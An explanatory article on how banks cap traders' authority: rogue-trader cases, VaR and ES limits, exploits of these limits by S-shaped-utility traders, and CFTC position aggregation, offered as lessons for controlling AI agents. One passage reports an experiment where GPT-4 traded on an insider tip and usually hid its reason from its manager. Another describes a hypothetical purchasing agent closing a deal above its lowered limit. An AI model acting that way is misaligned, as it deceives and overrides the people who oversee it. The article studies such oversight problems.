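# Trading limits and rogue traders: what finance teaches about capping the authority of AI agents

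## How a bank gives a trader authority and caps it

A trading limit is a cap that a bank sets on how much a trader or desk of traders may hold or risk. Banks set these limits because a trader can commit the whole firm. Seconds after a trader agrees a price, the bank can own or owe something worth millions.

The best-known cases are failures, in which people usually called rogue traders exceeded their authority. Barings had authorised Nick Leeson to do only low-risk arbitrage from Singapore, but he lost £927 million on unauthorised positions and brought down the bank, then more than 230 years old, in February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Jérôme Kerviel of Société Générale hid a €49 billion position at a desk with a €125 million limit and left the bank with an overall loss of €4.9 billion in January 2008,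 according to its internal investigation, *Mission Green* (2008).

A similar problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as placing orders or making payments. Whoever deploys an agent wants to give it some authority and keep the rest, as banks have been trying to do with people for decades.

### One trade, from order to settlement

Suppose a bank guarantees wheat prices to its customers. In July it promises to sell a miller a million bushels in December at $6 a bushel. The bank will lose money on the promise if wheat costs more than that by December, so it buys wheat futures, which gain value when the price of wheat rises. *Futures Market Basics*, published by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, defines a futures contract as an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a later date,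 in an amount and at a price agreed now. If each contract covers 5,000 bushels, the bank's trader has to buy 200 December contracts.

The trader works in the front office, the part of the bank that makes trades. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a manual for bank examiners with pages from February 1998, has the trader check that the purchase fits within the limits before making it. The check comes first because a trade takes seconds and binds the bank at once.

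The order goes through a broker to the exchange, where somebody else is willing to sell. A clearing house then steps in between buyer and seller as what the law firm Foley & Lardner (2021) calls the "central counterparty", so the two are no longer tied to each other. If the original seller goes bankrupt in October, the bank still has its contracts, and the clearing house has to deal with the default.

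The clearing house demands security, called margin, for taking on that risk. Margin is typically 2 to 10 percent of a contract's value, according to *The Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work*, and it works as a performance bond, not a down payment. At 5 percent, the bank puts up $300,000 for wheat worth $6 million. The $6 million is the notional, the face value of what the contracts refer to, and losses depend on it rather than on the deposit. The clearing house reprices the contracts every day. If wheat falls by 10 cents, which is less than 2 percent, the position loses $100,000, a third of the deposit.

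The trader also fills in a ticket with the time, contract, amount and price, and the ticket goes to the back office. People there check it, book the trade and make the payments. They also handle confirmation and reconciliation, which matter a great deal when a trader is dishonest. Confirmation means asking the other side whether the trade exists and on what terms. Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same positions, such as the bank's own books and the broker's report of contracts and margin.

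Many banks also have a middle office, which measures the risk. Its staff revalue the position at prices that do not come from the trader and compare the result with the limits. The Federal Reserve's *Trading Risk Management*, a course for examiners, assigns market risk limits to the front office, valuation to the middle office, and verification and settlement to the back office. At smaller banks, the back office may also measure the risk.

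In November the trader sells 200 December contracts, which cancels the purchase. Most futures end this way, before delivery, according to *Futures Education* from the clearing house OCC. If wheat has reached $6.50 by then, the contracts have made $500,000, the same amount that the promise to the miller now costs.

### What counts as a breach

The bank has set out in a written mandate what this trader may do, which is to trade wheat futures on one exchange to cover the bank's price promises to millers and grain merchants. European supervisors call the mandate the trader's "terms of reference". The *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2011), issued by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, allow traders to deal only in compliance with it.

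The bank also caps the trader's position, meaning what the trader currently holds or owes, at 300 contracts net and 500 gross. Net subtracts offsetting holdings from each other, while gross adds them all up. Suppose that before the December contracts close, a grain merchant asks for a guaranteed selling price for March. The bank now needs something that gains if wheat gets cheaper, so the trader sells March contracts, and then a second miller calls.

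| Trade | December | March | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 200 December contracts for the first miller | +200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Sells 150 March contracts for the grain merchant | +200 | −150 | 50 | 350 |
| Buys 200 December contracts for the second miller | +400 | −150 | 250 | 550 |

After the last trade, the net position is well inside its limit, but the gross position is 50 contracts over its own, which is a breach. It would still be a breach if the trader had reported it at once or had miscounted.

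Whether the excess is also unauthorised trading depends on whether it was approved. Under the Federal Reserve manual, traders should get at least oral approval from a senior manager outside the trading area before they exceed a limit, and written approval should be kept on file. The manual adds that "Limits need not be absolute". The 50 contracts are an excess the bank has accepted if the trader had that approval, and unauthorised trading otherwise. Trading outside the mandate is also unauthorised, even within every numerical limit, so this trader would not be authorised to trade even ten contracts of crude oil.

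A bank can enforce a hard limit, where the order system refuses the third trade, or a soft limit, which lets the trade go through and sends somebody a report.

### Two kinds of cap

The caps described so far are meant to protect the bank from its own trader. Exchanges and regulators also set caps, called position limits, to protect the market from any one holder who gets too big. The term is used loosely, and the Federal Reserve's manual also applies it to a bank's internal caps.

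The CFTC says it sets position limits to curb excessive speculation, which can cause sudden and unwarranted price changes. The limits are lower in the month when a contract matures, because buyers may then demand the goods and a very large holder can do the most damage. The CFTC considers limits unnecessary for major currencies, because those markets are so deep that nobody is likely to dominate them. A bank still needs to limit its own currency traders, because they can lose huge sums without moving the price.

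A bank can also exceed the CFTC's limit while each of its traders stays within the bank's own limits. For example, the bank might allow ten traders to hold 300 wheat contracts each. The CFTC treats holdings under common ownership or control as one trader's, so it counts 3,000 contracts for the bank, which may be too many.

Andy Saberi, an experienced private trader, confused the two purposes at some cost. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, heard his case in *Saberi v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2007). On Friday, August 11, 2000, he was short 83 contracts for frozen pork bellies, so he would gain if the price fell. The limit was 150 contracts, but it was due to drop to 50 at Monday's close. On Monday he sold ten more, and one of his brokers called to tell him to cut back. He did not, and later testified that "when I'm losing half a million dollars nobody told me to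 get out".

This complaint would make some sense if made to an employer, but the exchange was not there to protect his money. His 93 contracts were about 18 percent of the open August contracts. Other traders who had to sell could not find enough buyers, the price dropped steeply, and he made about $55,000 by waiting to buy. The CFTC found that his waiting had affected the market's liquidity, which is the kind of effect the limit was meant to prevent.

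### Why intent does not matter

Saberi held 93 contracts when he was allowed 50. He and the CFTC disagreed about whether he had broken the limit on purpose, but the Ninth Circuit held that he was liable either way, because neither the statute nor the exchange's rule requires intent. The judges took intent into account only for the penalty, finding that a deliberate breach justified a fine of $110,000, roughly twice his profit.

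A charge of exceeding a position limit can rest on little more than two numbers, the position and the limit. In 2019 the CFTC settled charges against a firm called ARMKAT, which had held 900 soybean oil contracts against a limit of 540 (CFTC, 2019). In *Recent CFTC Enforcement Action Against Non-US Fund Manager* (2019), the law firm Ropes & Gray warns fund managers that liability is strict and that violations are relatively straightforward for regulators to establish. A position over the limit at any time of day is a violation, even if the trader reduces it before the close, as the CFTC reminded traders in an advisory reported by the futures industry association FIA (2010).

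Rules about intent are much harder to apply. Spoofing, for instance, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it. Honest traders cancel orders too, so the case depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. Latham & Watkins' *How Selig May Approach CFTC Agricultural Enforcement* describes a manipulation case against the food companies Kraft and Mondelez over wheat trading in 2011. The CFTC sued in 2015, and the case ended in 2022 with a $16 million penalty and no admissions.

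Those seven years should not be given too much weight, because a 2019 settlement had collapsed over an alleged breach of confidentiality, and Saberi's case also took nearly seven years from the breach to the appeal ruling. A countable limit does not make litigation quick, but it does settle the most difficult question, which is whether the trader exceeded his authority. Nobody disputed that Saberi was over the limit. He argued instead that a first breach did not count as a rule violation, that the rules had not given him fair notice and that the sanctions were excessive.

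Inside a bank the advantage is greater, because a manager needs an answer the same day. In October 2007 Société Générale's risk department reported that Kerviel's desk was €10 million over its limit and listed the overnight holdings in three shares that had caused the excess. To establish that much, the department needed a list of positions and no theory of what Kerviel was up to. (The count does depend on honest records, and both Leeson and Kerviel falsified theirs.)

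Limits drawn this way forbid some trades that would do no harm. In the wheat example, the 50 excess contracts cover a promise to a real customer, and the bank is safer with them. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch Commodities, Inc* (2024) provides a real example. The firm exceeded a limit of 2,000 natural gas contracts by between about 200 and nearly 1,000. Regulators exempt genuine hedges, but some of these positions did not qualify because the firm had not collected the written representations that the exemption requires. The firm paid $1.5 million, partly for poor monitoring, though the order contains no finding that the excess moved the price of gas.

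A cap also has the drawback of allowing harm that stays under it. Suppose the trader has no customers to cover but buys 300 wheat contracts, expecting the price to rise. If the price falls by 60 cents, the bank loses $900,000 without the trader breaking any limit. The mandate forbids the trade because it allows trading only on behalf of customers. But this is a rule about the trade's purpose, so someone has to compare the contracts with the customer files to enforce it.

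Exemptions also make a limit depend on a trade's purpose, and the Merrill Lynch order describes how this can go wrong. The firm's warning system added the exemption to the limit by default and raised an alert only when a position came near the total. Below that level, the system didn't prompt anyone to check whether the position's purpose qualified for the exemption. Limits probably have to depend on purpose to some extent, because a cap with no exceptions would stop too much useful business. The sensible arrangement is to require permission based on the size of the position, and to have someone outside the trading desk judge the trade's purpose before it goes ahead.

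### Why people concerned with AI agents look to this record

People wanted to delegate without losing control long before futures or software existed. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, treats limiting an agent's authority as a classic problem of agency law, the law on people who act for others. Finance offers an unusually well-documented and quantified version of this problem.

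Losses can also build quickly. A quarter of Barings' eventual gross losses fell on a single day, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. An AI agent connected to an order system can place orders faster than a supervisor can read them, so an evening review may come too late. An agent can also exceed its limit in a slow negotiation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises days into the talks that it meant $10,000, and changes the figure in its system. Somebody phoned Saberi when his limit changed while he held his position, but this agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit.

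A delegate may also know things that the supervisor does not. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, act as a trader under pressure and gave it an insider tip. In most runs GPT-4 traded on the tip, and it usually hid its reason from its manager. The strictest ban on illegal trading brought the rate of such trades to just above zero. GPT-4's rate is weak evidence about current models. But however often an agent hides its reasons, a manager who relies on the reasons it gives has to trust the agent, whereas anyone can check the size of its order.

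Proposals for AI agents have started to resemble a trader's limit sheet. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) uses existing US market-access rules as its model. Under its proposal, any system that can place orders needs pre-trade limits, controlled access, monitoring and review, and the part that picks the trades must be unable to change the limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the quantities to cap, including the value of a single order, gross and net exposure, daily loss and the number of orders in a given period. It also has a counterpart to the mandate. An agent permitted to trade three named shares is refused if it tries to buy an option, even when the broker and the account could handle the order.

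## Choosing what to cap

The wheat trader's limit of 300 contracts caps the size of a position. A bank can also cap what the position would lose if the price moved, what it might lose on a bad day, or what it has already lost. A trader can far exceed one of these caps while staying well within another, so the bank has to decide which ones it needs.

The table gives an example of each limit for the wheat trader. In these examples, wheat costs $6 a bushel and its volatility (the standard deviation of its price changes) is 30 percent a year. If daily price changes also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the first four limits each allow roughly 300 contracts.

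| What the bank caps | Example for the wheat trader | What the bank needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Notional | Hold contracts on no more than $9 million of wheat | A list of positions and current prices |
| Sensitivity to price | Lose no more than $150,000 if wheat moves 10 cents | The same, plus a pricing model if the trader deals in options |
| Value at risk (VaR) | Have at most a 1 percent chance of losing more than $400,000 in a day | The same, plus estimates of how much prices vary and how far they move together |
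| Expected shortfall (ES) | Lose no more than $450,000 on average over the worst 1 percent of days | The same, plus an estimate of how bad the rare days are |
| Loss to date (stop-loss) | Close the position, or ask a senior manager, after losing $200,000 in a month | Past trades, and prices that do not come from the trader |

### What each cap catches and misses

A notional limit is the easiest to check, because anyone with a list of the trades can do it, and an order system can do it before a trade goes out. It also guards against problems other than price moves, such as holding more contracts than the bank could sell quickly. But it treats all assets alike. Nine million dollars of three-month government bills are very unlikely to lose even 1 percent in a day, while the same amount of shares in a small mining company might lose 20 percent. *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives*, a Comptroller's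 Handbook guide for examiners of US banks, therefore does not accept notional limits on their own.

A sensitivity limit caps the loss from a given price move, which makes different assets comparable. This loss is easy to calculate for futures but harder for options, which give the buyer a right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Suppose the trader sells customers the right to buy a million bushels of wheat at $7 while wheat costs $6. The customers will probably never use that right, so a 10-cent rise might cost the bank only $20,000, as much as if it had sold 40 futures contracts. If wheat reaches $8, the customers will almost certainly use it, and another 10-cent rise would cost the bank nearly $100,000, about five times as much as before, even though the trader has made no new trades.

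Delta is the sensitivity of an option's value to the price of the underlying asset, and gamma is the rate at which delta changes as that price moves. The Comptroller's Handbook calls for dealers with sizeable option positions to limit both, along with vega, the sensitivity to changes in volatility. All three are calculated with a pricing model. If the business that uses the model also built it, as is often the case, someone independent should maintain it.

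VaR also accounts for how likely price moves are. It can combine wheat, currencies and bonds into one figure, which makes it popular with bank executives. Its great weakness is that it marks only where the worst losses begin. A 99 percent VaR can be $400,000 whether the worst day would cost $500,000 or $500 million. ES averages the losses beyond the VaR threshold, which is why regulators switched to it. As Herdegen, Khan and Munari recount in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024), the Basel III banking rules replaced VaR with ES as the official measure of market risk.

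A stop-loss needs no forecast. It catches losses from any cause, including causes the bank's risk model left out, and it counts losses on positions the trader still holds. But it acts only after money has been lost, so a trader who has sold insurance against a market crash shows a steady profit and doesn't trigger the limit until the crash. The period the limit covers also matters, because someone who loses $15,000 every day never reaches a daily limit of $20,000 but passes the monthly limit in the table on the fourteenth day. According to the Comptroller's Handbook, many banks use a stop-loss mainly to start a conversation with management, and may decide to keep the position.

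### How a VaR limit turns into a cap on size

A VaR limit sounds quite different from a notional limit, but for a trader who holds a single ordinary asset it amounts to the same thing. Call the value of the position P and the standard deviation of the asset's daily price change s. If we ignore drift, which is the price's average daily rise, the trader's daily result has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of P × s. Under a normal distribution, one day in a hundred brings a loss of more than 2.326 standard deviations. The 99 percent VaR is therefore 2.326 × s × P, and if it may not exceed a limit R, then

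P ≤ R / (2.326 × s)

Suppose a trader has a one-day value-at-risk limit of €1 million at 99 percent confidence, and the asset has a volatility of 20 percent a year. A year has about 252 trading days, so dividing by the square root of 252 gives a daily volatility of 1.26 percent. If returns are normally distributed, the loss should exceed 2.33 times that, or about 2.9 percent, on only 1 percent of days. The trader can therefore hold about €34 million of the asset.

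Drift makes little difference over one day. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) gives a fuller formula that includes it. If the asset earns 8 percent a year more than cash, including drift raises the cap only from €34.1 million to €34.5 million.

For a position like this, the formula for ES differs from the one for VaR only in its constant. The average loss over the worst 1 percent of days is 2.665 standard deviations, so an ES limit of €1 million allows a position of about €30 million. The choice between the two measures begins to matter when rare losses are much worse than a normal distribution implies, as they can be with options.

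Unlike a fixed notional cap, the VaR cap moves with measured volatility. If measured volatility halves to 10 percent, the trader can hold €68 million, even though nobody at the bank has decided to trust them with more. The asset may have become safer, or the bank may have measured an unusually quiet year. If volatility then jumps to 40 percent, the cap falls to €17 million, and a trader holding the full amount has to sell three quarters of the position, probably while other banks with similar formulas are selling too.

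Changing how risk is measured can also move the cap, so whoever chooses the model has some say over how much the trader can hold. At JPMorgan in 2012, a new VaR model lowered the measured risk of a portfolio that had gone over its limit.

### A trader who barely minds a disaster

So far, the trader has not particularly wanted to get around the limit. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017), the mathematicians John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo examine what happens when the trader does. They describe the trader with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the trader likes it. The trader picks the position with the highest average utility.

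Each extra million that Armstrong and Brigo's trader loses hurts less than the one before, whereas for a cautious person it would hurt more. Each extra million gained also pleases the trader less, so a graph of the trader's utility is shaped like an S. For example, utility could be the square root of a gain and minus twice the square root of a loss, both measured in millions of euros. Losing €100 million would then be only ten times as bad as losing €1 million.

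The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed preferences of this shape in experiments, but a rational trader could have them too. A trader who ruins a bank loses the same job and reputation whether the bank loses £200 million or £900 million. Shareholders' losses are similarly limited, to what they invested. The model would also fit an AI agent whose score could not fall below some minimum.

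Suppose the bank sets a 99 percent expected shortfall (ES) limit of €1 million and applies it only to the final result. The trader builds a position that earns €1 million in nearly every case and loses a large sum in the rest. All four versions in this table have an ES of exactly €1 million.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Trader's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | €3 million | 0.978 |
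| 1 in 1,000 | €19 million | 0.990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €199 million | 0.997 |
| 1 in 100,000 | €1,999 million | 0.999 |

To check the second row, we can take the worst 1,000 of 100,000 imagined outcomes. The bank loses €19 million in 100 of them and gains €1 million in the other 900. The gains offset €900 million of the €1,900 million in losses, which leaves an average loss of €1 million per outcome.

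A VaR limit does even less to restrict the loss. The loss occurs in fewer than 1 percent of cases, so it doesn't affect the 99 percent VaR, which is a gain of €1 million in every row. The loss in the last row could be a thousand times larger without changing that figure.

The average profit is €980,000 in all four rows, so the bank would surely prefer the first, but the trader prefers the last. As the disaster becomes rarer, the loss that the ES limit allows grows in proportion, but the trader's dislike of it grows only with the square root of the loss. That dislike multiplied by the probability of the disaster therefore approaches zero, and the trader's utility approaches 1, the utility of a guaranteed €1 million.

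The same argument works for a gain of €10 million or €1 billion, because the trader can again make the disaster rare and large enough to satisfy the limit. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, under certain assumptions about the market, an ES limit on the final outcome doesn't reduce the utility that such a trader can attain. Lowering the limit from €1 million to €1,000 would not help. The same holds for VaR, which is never stricter than ES at the same confidence level. In *Curbing rogue behaviour*, an article for practitioners, Brigo and Armstrong conclude that "a rogue trader couldn't care less if you imposed VAR or ES constraints".

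Unlike Leeson and Kerviel, the trader in the theorem reports every position honestly and never exceeds the limit, so better record-keeping would not solve this problem.

### What the theorem assumes

The result depends a lot on how the trader feels about extreme losses. A trader whose dislike grew in proportion to the loss would gain nothing by moving down the table, and one whose dislike grew faster than that would want to move up. Real traders may well fear prison, lawsuits or losing deferred bonuses, and it is hard to know how much these fears grow between a loss of €200 million and one of €2 billion. Armstrong and Brigo give good reasons to plan for an S-shaped trader, but they do not measure how common such traders are.

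Somebody also has to pay the trader the €1 million. In effect, the trader sells insurance against a disaster. The average payout on that insurance is €20,000 in every row of the table, so the buyer pays 50 times the average payout. As the trader aims for larger gains under the same limit, that multiple approaches 100.

Armstrong and Brigo's theorem assumes a complete market, in which the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a known price. It also assumes that the markup on insurance against the worst outcomes has no upper bound. The Black–Scholes model, the standard model of share and option prices, meets both conditions as long as the expected return on shares differs from the return on cash.

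But the markup rises slowly. A share index might earn 8 percent a year more than cash on average, with 20 percent volatility. In the Black–Scholes model, the markup on one-year insurance for that index reaches 50 only for falls of nearly ten standard deviations, which have a probability below one in 10²². To make €1 million this way, the trader would have to promise a payout larger than all the money in the world, and nobody would believe the promise. ES limits do have the gap described in the theorem, but with ordinary numbers the Black–Scholes version is poor evidence that a trader could exploit it.

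Armstrong and Brigo's *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2020) provides better evidence because it doesn't assume a complete market. It traces the problem to the fact that ES grows in proportion to a position's size. Suppose a position usually gains €1 million but loses €9 million one time in 1,000. Its 99 percent ES is zero. A position a hundred times as large can lose €900 million, but its ES is still zero. If a trader can find any position like this at no cost, an ES limit will not restrict the position's size.

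Armstrong and Brigo looked for such positions in real prices. They collected the buying and selling prices, on five days in February, of S&P 500 share index options expiring on 22 March 2014. They estimated the probability of each level the index might reach with two models, one fitted to past returns and one to the option prices. On all five days and under both models, they found portfolios that cost nothing, could make a profit and had zero or negative ES. This was true when ES covered the worst 1 percent of outcomes (the 99 percent level), and even when it covered only the worst 0.4 percent.

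These results show that the gap can exist outside an idealised market, but not how much a trader could earn from it. Armstrong and Brigo assumed that the trader could buy any quantity at the quoted price, but a very large order would move the price. Their first model relied on random simulation, and two runs for the same day gave noticeably different thresholds. They did not intend the second model to be realistic. The outcome also depends heavily on the probability model. That dependence is a risk, because an ambitious trader can look for disasters that the bank's model treats as much less likely than the market does, and sell insurance against them.

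ES limits work much better with simpler assets. The same paper finds that if all returns follow a normal distribution, a trader can defeat a 99 percent ES limit only when expected returns above cash exceed 2.665 standard deviations. Armstrong and Brigo consider this unrealistic over a year or less. *S-shaped Utility Maximization with VaR Constraint and Partial Information* (2025) describes a model in which a VaR limit on final wealth restricts an investor with S-shaped utility in some cases. The theorem therefore does not prove that VaR and ES limits never work.

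The problem with scaling can also arise without an S-shaped trader. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) considers a more conventional investor who wants a high expected return and a low measured risk. In some markets, this investor can improve any portfolio on both counts, so no portfolio is best. Herdegen and colleagues find that a position that loses money or only breaks even on average will exceed an ES limit if the trader makes it large enough. It may never exceed a VaR limit. The dangerous positions under an ES limit are those that look profitable on average, which are also the ones a manager is least likely to question.

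### What changes when the bank checks all the time

Banks usually measure the risk of a trader's positions at least once a day rather than waiting for the final result. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse therefore studied a limit that applies at every moment. The risk manager assumes that the trader will keep the current holdings for a short period, such as a day, and calculates the VaR or ES over that period.

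This works against a trader who can only buy and sell the asset. The trader could try to imitate the payoffs in the table by trading shares. Shortly before the end, however, the share price might be at the level that separates a gain of €1 million from a loss of €199 million. A tiny price move would then decide the outcome, and the trader would need an enormous number of shares to reproduce it. With daily VaR capped at €1 million and volatility at 20 percent, the trader can hold only €34 million, as derived above, so the strategy fails. Armstrong and colleagues prove that whenever a VaR or ES limit works in their model, a notional limit would have the same effect.

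The proof's one condition is that the asset's Sharpe ratio (its expected return above cash divided by its volatility) is not too high. Above a certain threshold, a larger position reduces the measured risk, because the expected profit outweighs the possible loss. For a one-day 99 percent VaR, the threshold is about 37 on an annual basis. The asset with an extra return of 8 percent and a volatility of 20 percent has a ratio of 0.4, so the condition hardly matters in practice. Over a one-year horizon the threshold falls to about 2.3, which is one reason to measure risk over short periods.

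Even an effective limit can be too loose. In one numerical example, Armstrong and colleagues let the trader invest in an asset with an expected return of 15 percent and a volatility of 25 percent. Under a tight ES limit, a cautious manager is slightly better off than if the trader had held only cash. Once the limit exceeds about 130 percent of the starting capital, the manager is worse off than with cash. The trader also takes the largest position allowed whenever the portfolio is in loss, so the cap has to be small enough for the bank to tolerate that position when it is already losing money.

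The protection disappears again if the trader may use derivatives, such as options. The trader can then buy the payoff directly instead of imitating it with a huge holding of shares. The ES is low at purchase because the disaster is so unlikely. If the market moves towards the disaster and the ES approaches its limit, the trader exchanges the position for one with a larger but less likely loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a trader with limited liability can keep doing this without ever breaching the ES limit, and needs only a finite number of exchanges.

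This second proof again assumes that the trader can buy any derivative at its Black–Scholes price, in any quantity. In practice, a dealer would probably start asking questions after the first few exchanges. The result for shares assumes that the bank checks continuously and that prices never jump. If the bank checks only once a day, the trader can exceed the cap between checks, and a price can fall 10 percent overnight before anyone can sell. Research also continues on limits that apply only to the final loss, for example in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026), where CVaR is another name for ES.

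### When a crude cap is better

One response is to limit an average in which large losses count more than in proportion to their size, as Armstrong and Brigo propose. A simple way to do this is to square each loss. In the table of four payoffs, the average squared loss is 0.05 in the first row, then 0.4, 4 and 40, so a limit of 1 would reject the last two. They show that, in the Black–Scholes model, a trader whose utility has no upper bound cannot increase it without limit unless this kind of measure also worsens without limit. Herdegen and Khan, in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* (2022), suggest a variant called Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which is no more complicated to compute than ES and does not let traders scale up risky positions without limit.

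These measures are better than ES for this purpose, but they still require a probability for the disaster. A few decades of prices are too little data to distinguish an event that happens once in 100,000 cases from one that happens once in 10 million. If the bank's model assigns the lower probability to the loss of €1,999 million, the position's average squared loss falls from 40 to 0.4 and it passes.

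A crude cap avoids this problem. Suppose the bank forbids any position that could lose more than €20 million. The last two rows fail whatever their probability, and a clerk can see this from the terms of the contract. Some contracts, such as the options on wheat at $7, have no largest possible loss because the price of wheat has no upper limit. For these, the bank can cap the number of bushels or require the trader to buy protection above a certain price.

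The crude cap is clearly better when the trader has a reason to look for mistakes in the risk model or can influence it. It is also better when somebody has to check a trade in seconds without specialist help. In thinly traded markets there may be no good price history to put into a model, and the Comptroller's Handbook describes notional limits as very useful there. For a trader who deals only in one ordinary asset, a VaR limit is just a notional limit that changes with measured volatility, which may or may not be welcome.

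Refined measures are worth the added complexity when a desk holds many different assets. A notional cap loose enough for government bills would allow far too much risk in mining shares, while one that suits mining shares would leave a bond trader able to trade very little. A bank could cap each asset separately, but it would still not know how much it might lose if several fell together. Banks use VaR and ES to try to estimate that loss.

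Most banks need both a VaR limit and a fixed notional limit. A trader might have a VaR limit of €1 million and a notional limit of €40 million. At 20 percent volatility, the VaR limit caps the position at €34 million. If measured volatility halves, the VaR limit would allow €68 million, but the notional limit caps the position at €40 million. A separate cap on the largest possible payout covers any options, and a monthly stop-loss limits losses if any of these calculations are wrong.

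The fixed caps need not rule out large losses in every conceivable disaster. The Federal Reserve's manual considers it acceptable for a bank to hold positions that would lose heavily in remote events, provided that management has a sense of how large the losses could be and how it would respond. But the manual says that a bank should generally not trade a product until its managers and control staff understand it and can include it in their measurements. The safest cap on an option that only the trader knows how to value is therefore zero.

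## Adding up positions across accounts and markets

Any cap applies to a total, so someone has to decide which holdings to include. A trader with three accounts can keep each one under the cap and still far exceed it in total. So can a company that runs many copies of one AI agent, each with its own budget. Regulators have had to work this out in detail for position limits, because traders could otherwise get around a limit by opening another account or going to another exchange.

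### How regulators choose the number

Suppose just before delivery, one buyer holds December contracts for more wheat than the approved warehouses contain. The sellers cannot all deliver, so some of them have to buy back their contracts at whatever price the buyer asks.

For this reason the CFTC sets a low limit for the spot month, the final period before a contract expires. Its *Position Limits for Derivatives*, a guide to the US rules, gives the limit as no more than 25 percent of deliverable supply, the amount that sellers could realistically deliver. The limit for Chicago wheat is 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels, which implies an estimated supply of at least 24 million bushels.

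In earlier months the limit depends on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. One holder may generally have up to 10 percent of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5 percent of the rest. If wheat traders have 622,000 contracts open, the limit is 5,000 plus 14,300, or 19,300, which is the current limit.

| Contract | Federal limit in the spot month | Federal limit in other months |
|---|---|---|
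| Chicago wheat | 1,200 | 19,300 |
| Corn | 1,200 | 57,800 |
| Crude oil | 6,000, falling to 4,000 in the last days | None |
| Natural gas | 2,000 | None |

A speculator with the maximum position in wheat therefore has to close out more than nine-tenths of it by the spot month. During that month, the CFTC also counts contracts settled by delivery separately from those settled in cash. Otherwise a trader could hold contracts for most of the deliverable wheat and offset them on paper by selling cash-settled ones.

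Where there is no federal limit, as for oil and gas in most months, exchanges must set either their own limit or an accountability level. A trader may exceed an accountability level, but must then explain the position if the exchange asks, and stop adding to it or reduce it if the exchange orders it.

### The exemption for hedgers

A grain company that has promised to sell 10 million bushels at a fixed price may buy 2,000 wheat contracts to cover the promise, even in the spot month. The current US regulations, published online as eCFR's *Limits on Positions*, set three tests for a genuine hedge. It must stand in for a later transaction in the physical commodity, reduce the price risk of a commercial business, and arise from something the business owns, owes or provides, or expects to. For common types of hedge, the regulations also tie the size of the position to the size of the commitment,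 so the company could not buy 3,000 contracts against those 10 million bushels.

Banks have a harder time qualifying for the hedging exemption. A bank often takes on a customer's price risk through a swap, a contract to exchange payments that depend on a price, and then buys futures to offset that risk. The futures count as a hedge only if the swap is a hedge for the customer, and the customer must confirm this in writing. Until January 2023, banks could claim the exemption just because a position helped them manage financial risk.

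For the common types of hedge, a hedger needs the exchange's permission but not the CFTC's. Other types need approval in advance, but a hedger whose needs rise suddenly can apply within five business days of exceeding the limit. If the CFTC refuses, the hedger has to cut the position within a reasonable time but faces no penalty if it applied in good faith. This seems a good way to handle exceptions, because it allows urgent hedges and still requires someone outside the firm to look at the sales contracts.

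### Which accounts count as one holder

The CFTC starts with a trader's own accounts and adds every account whose trading they control, even if all the money in it belongs to someone else. It then adds every account in which they own 10 percent or more, even if someone else does the trading. The whole account counts, so a 10 percent owner of a company with 600 contracts has to count all 600. People who act together under an agreement count as one person. The CFTC made clear in its 2016 rule on adding up positions that the agreement can be implied.

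Suppose a trader has links to three accounts that hold Chicago wheat in the spot month, when the limit is 1,200 contracts.

| Account | Trader's link to it | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | Owns and trades it | 500 |
| A client's | Trades it under a power of attorney | 450 |
| A company's | Owns 15 percent, but others trade it | 400 |
| Total | | 1,350 |

No account holds even half the limit, yet her total is 150 contracts over it. If she cut her stake in the company to 8 percent, its 400 contracts would no longer count and her total would fall to 950. If she then agreed with the company's traders to buy wheat together, those 400 contracts would count again. Because the limit applies to the net position, her original total would have been only 450 if the client's account had sold 450 contracts instead of buying them.

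She could also keep her 15 percent and apply for an exemption on the grounds that the company trades independently. To qualify, the two sides must not know each other's trading decisions. They need separately developed trading systems, separate premises and written procedures to keep their trades secret from each other, and they may not share staff who control trading. A senior officer has to certify all this to the CFTC. The exemption does not cover accounts with substantially identical strategies if the same person holds them or controls their trading. Otherwise, someone could set up several supposedly independent funds and have them all make the same trade.

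Large fund managers find these rules expensive to follow, and their trade association, MFA, complains that tracking positions across affiliates has "little regulatory benefit". CFTC staff have partly agreed since 2017, issuing no-action letters, which are promises not to recommend enforcement. The CFTC said in 2022 that this relief included a narrower version of the rule on identical strategies. In 2025 the staff extended the relief until a future rule takes effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome relief CFTC staff extends no-action relief on position aggregation requirements* (2025).

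The exemption for independent traders makes sense for protecting a market, because two traders who don't know each other's plans are unlikely to squeeze it together. It would make much less sense for a bank's internal limits. If two independent desks both buy wheat and the price falls, the bank loses money on both positions, so it should add up all the positions whose losses it would bear, whoever made the decisions.

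### Amaranth's move to another exchange

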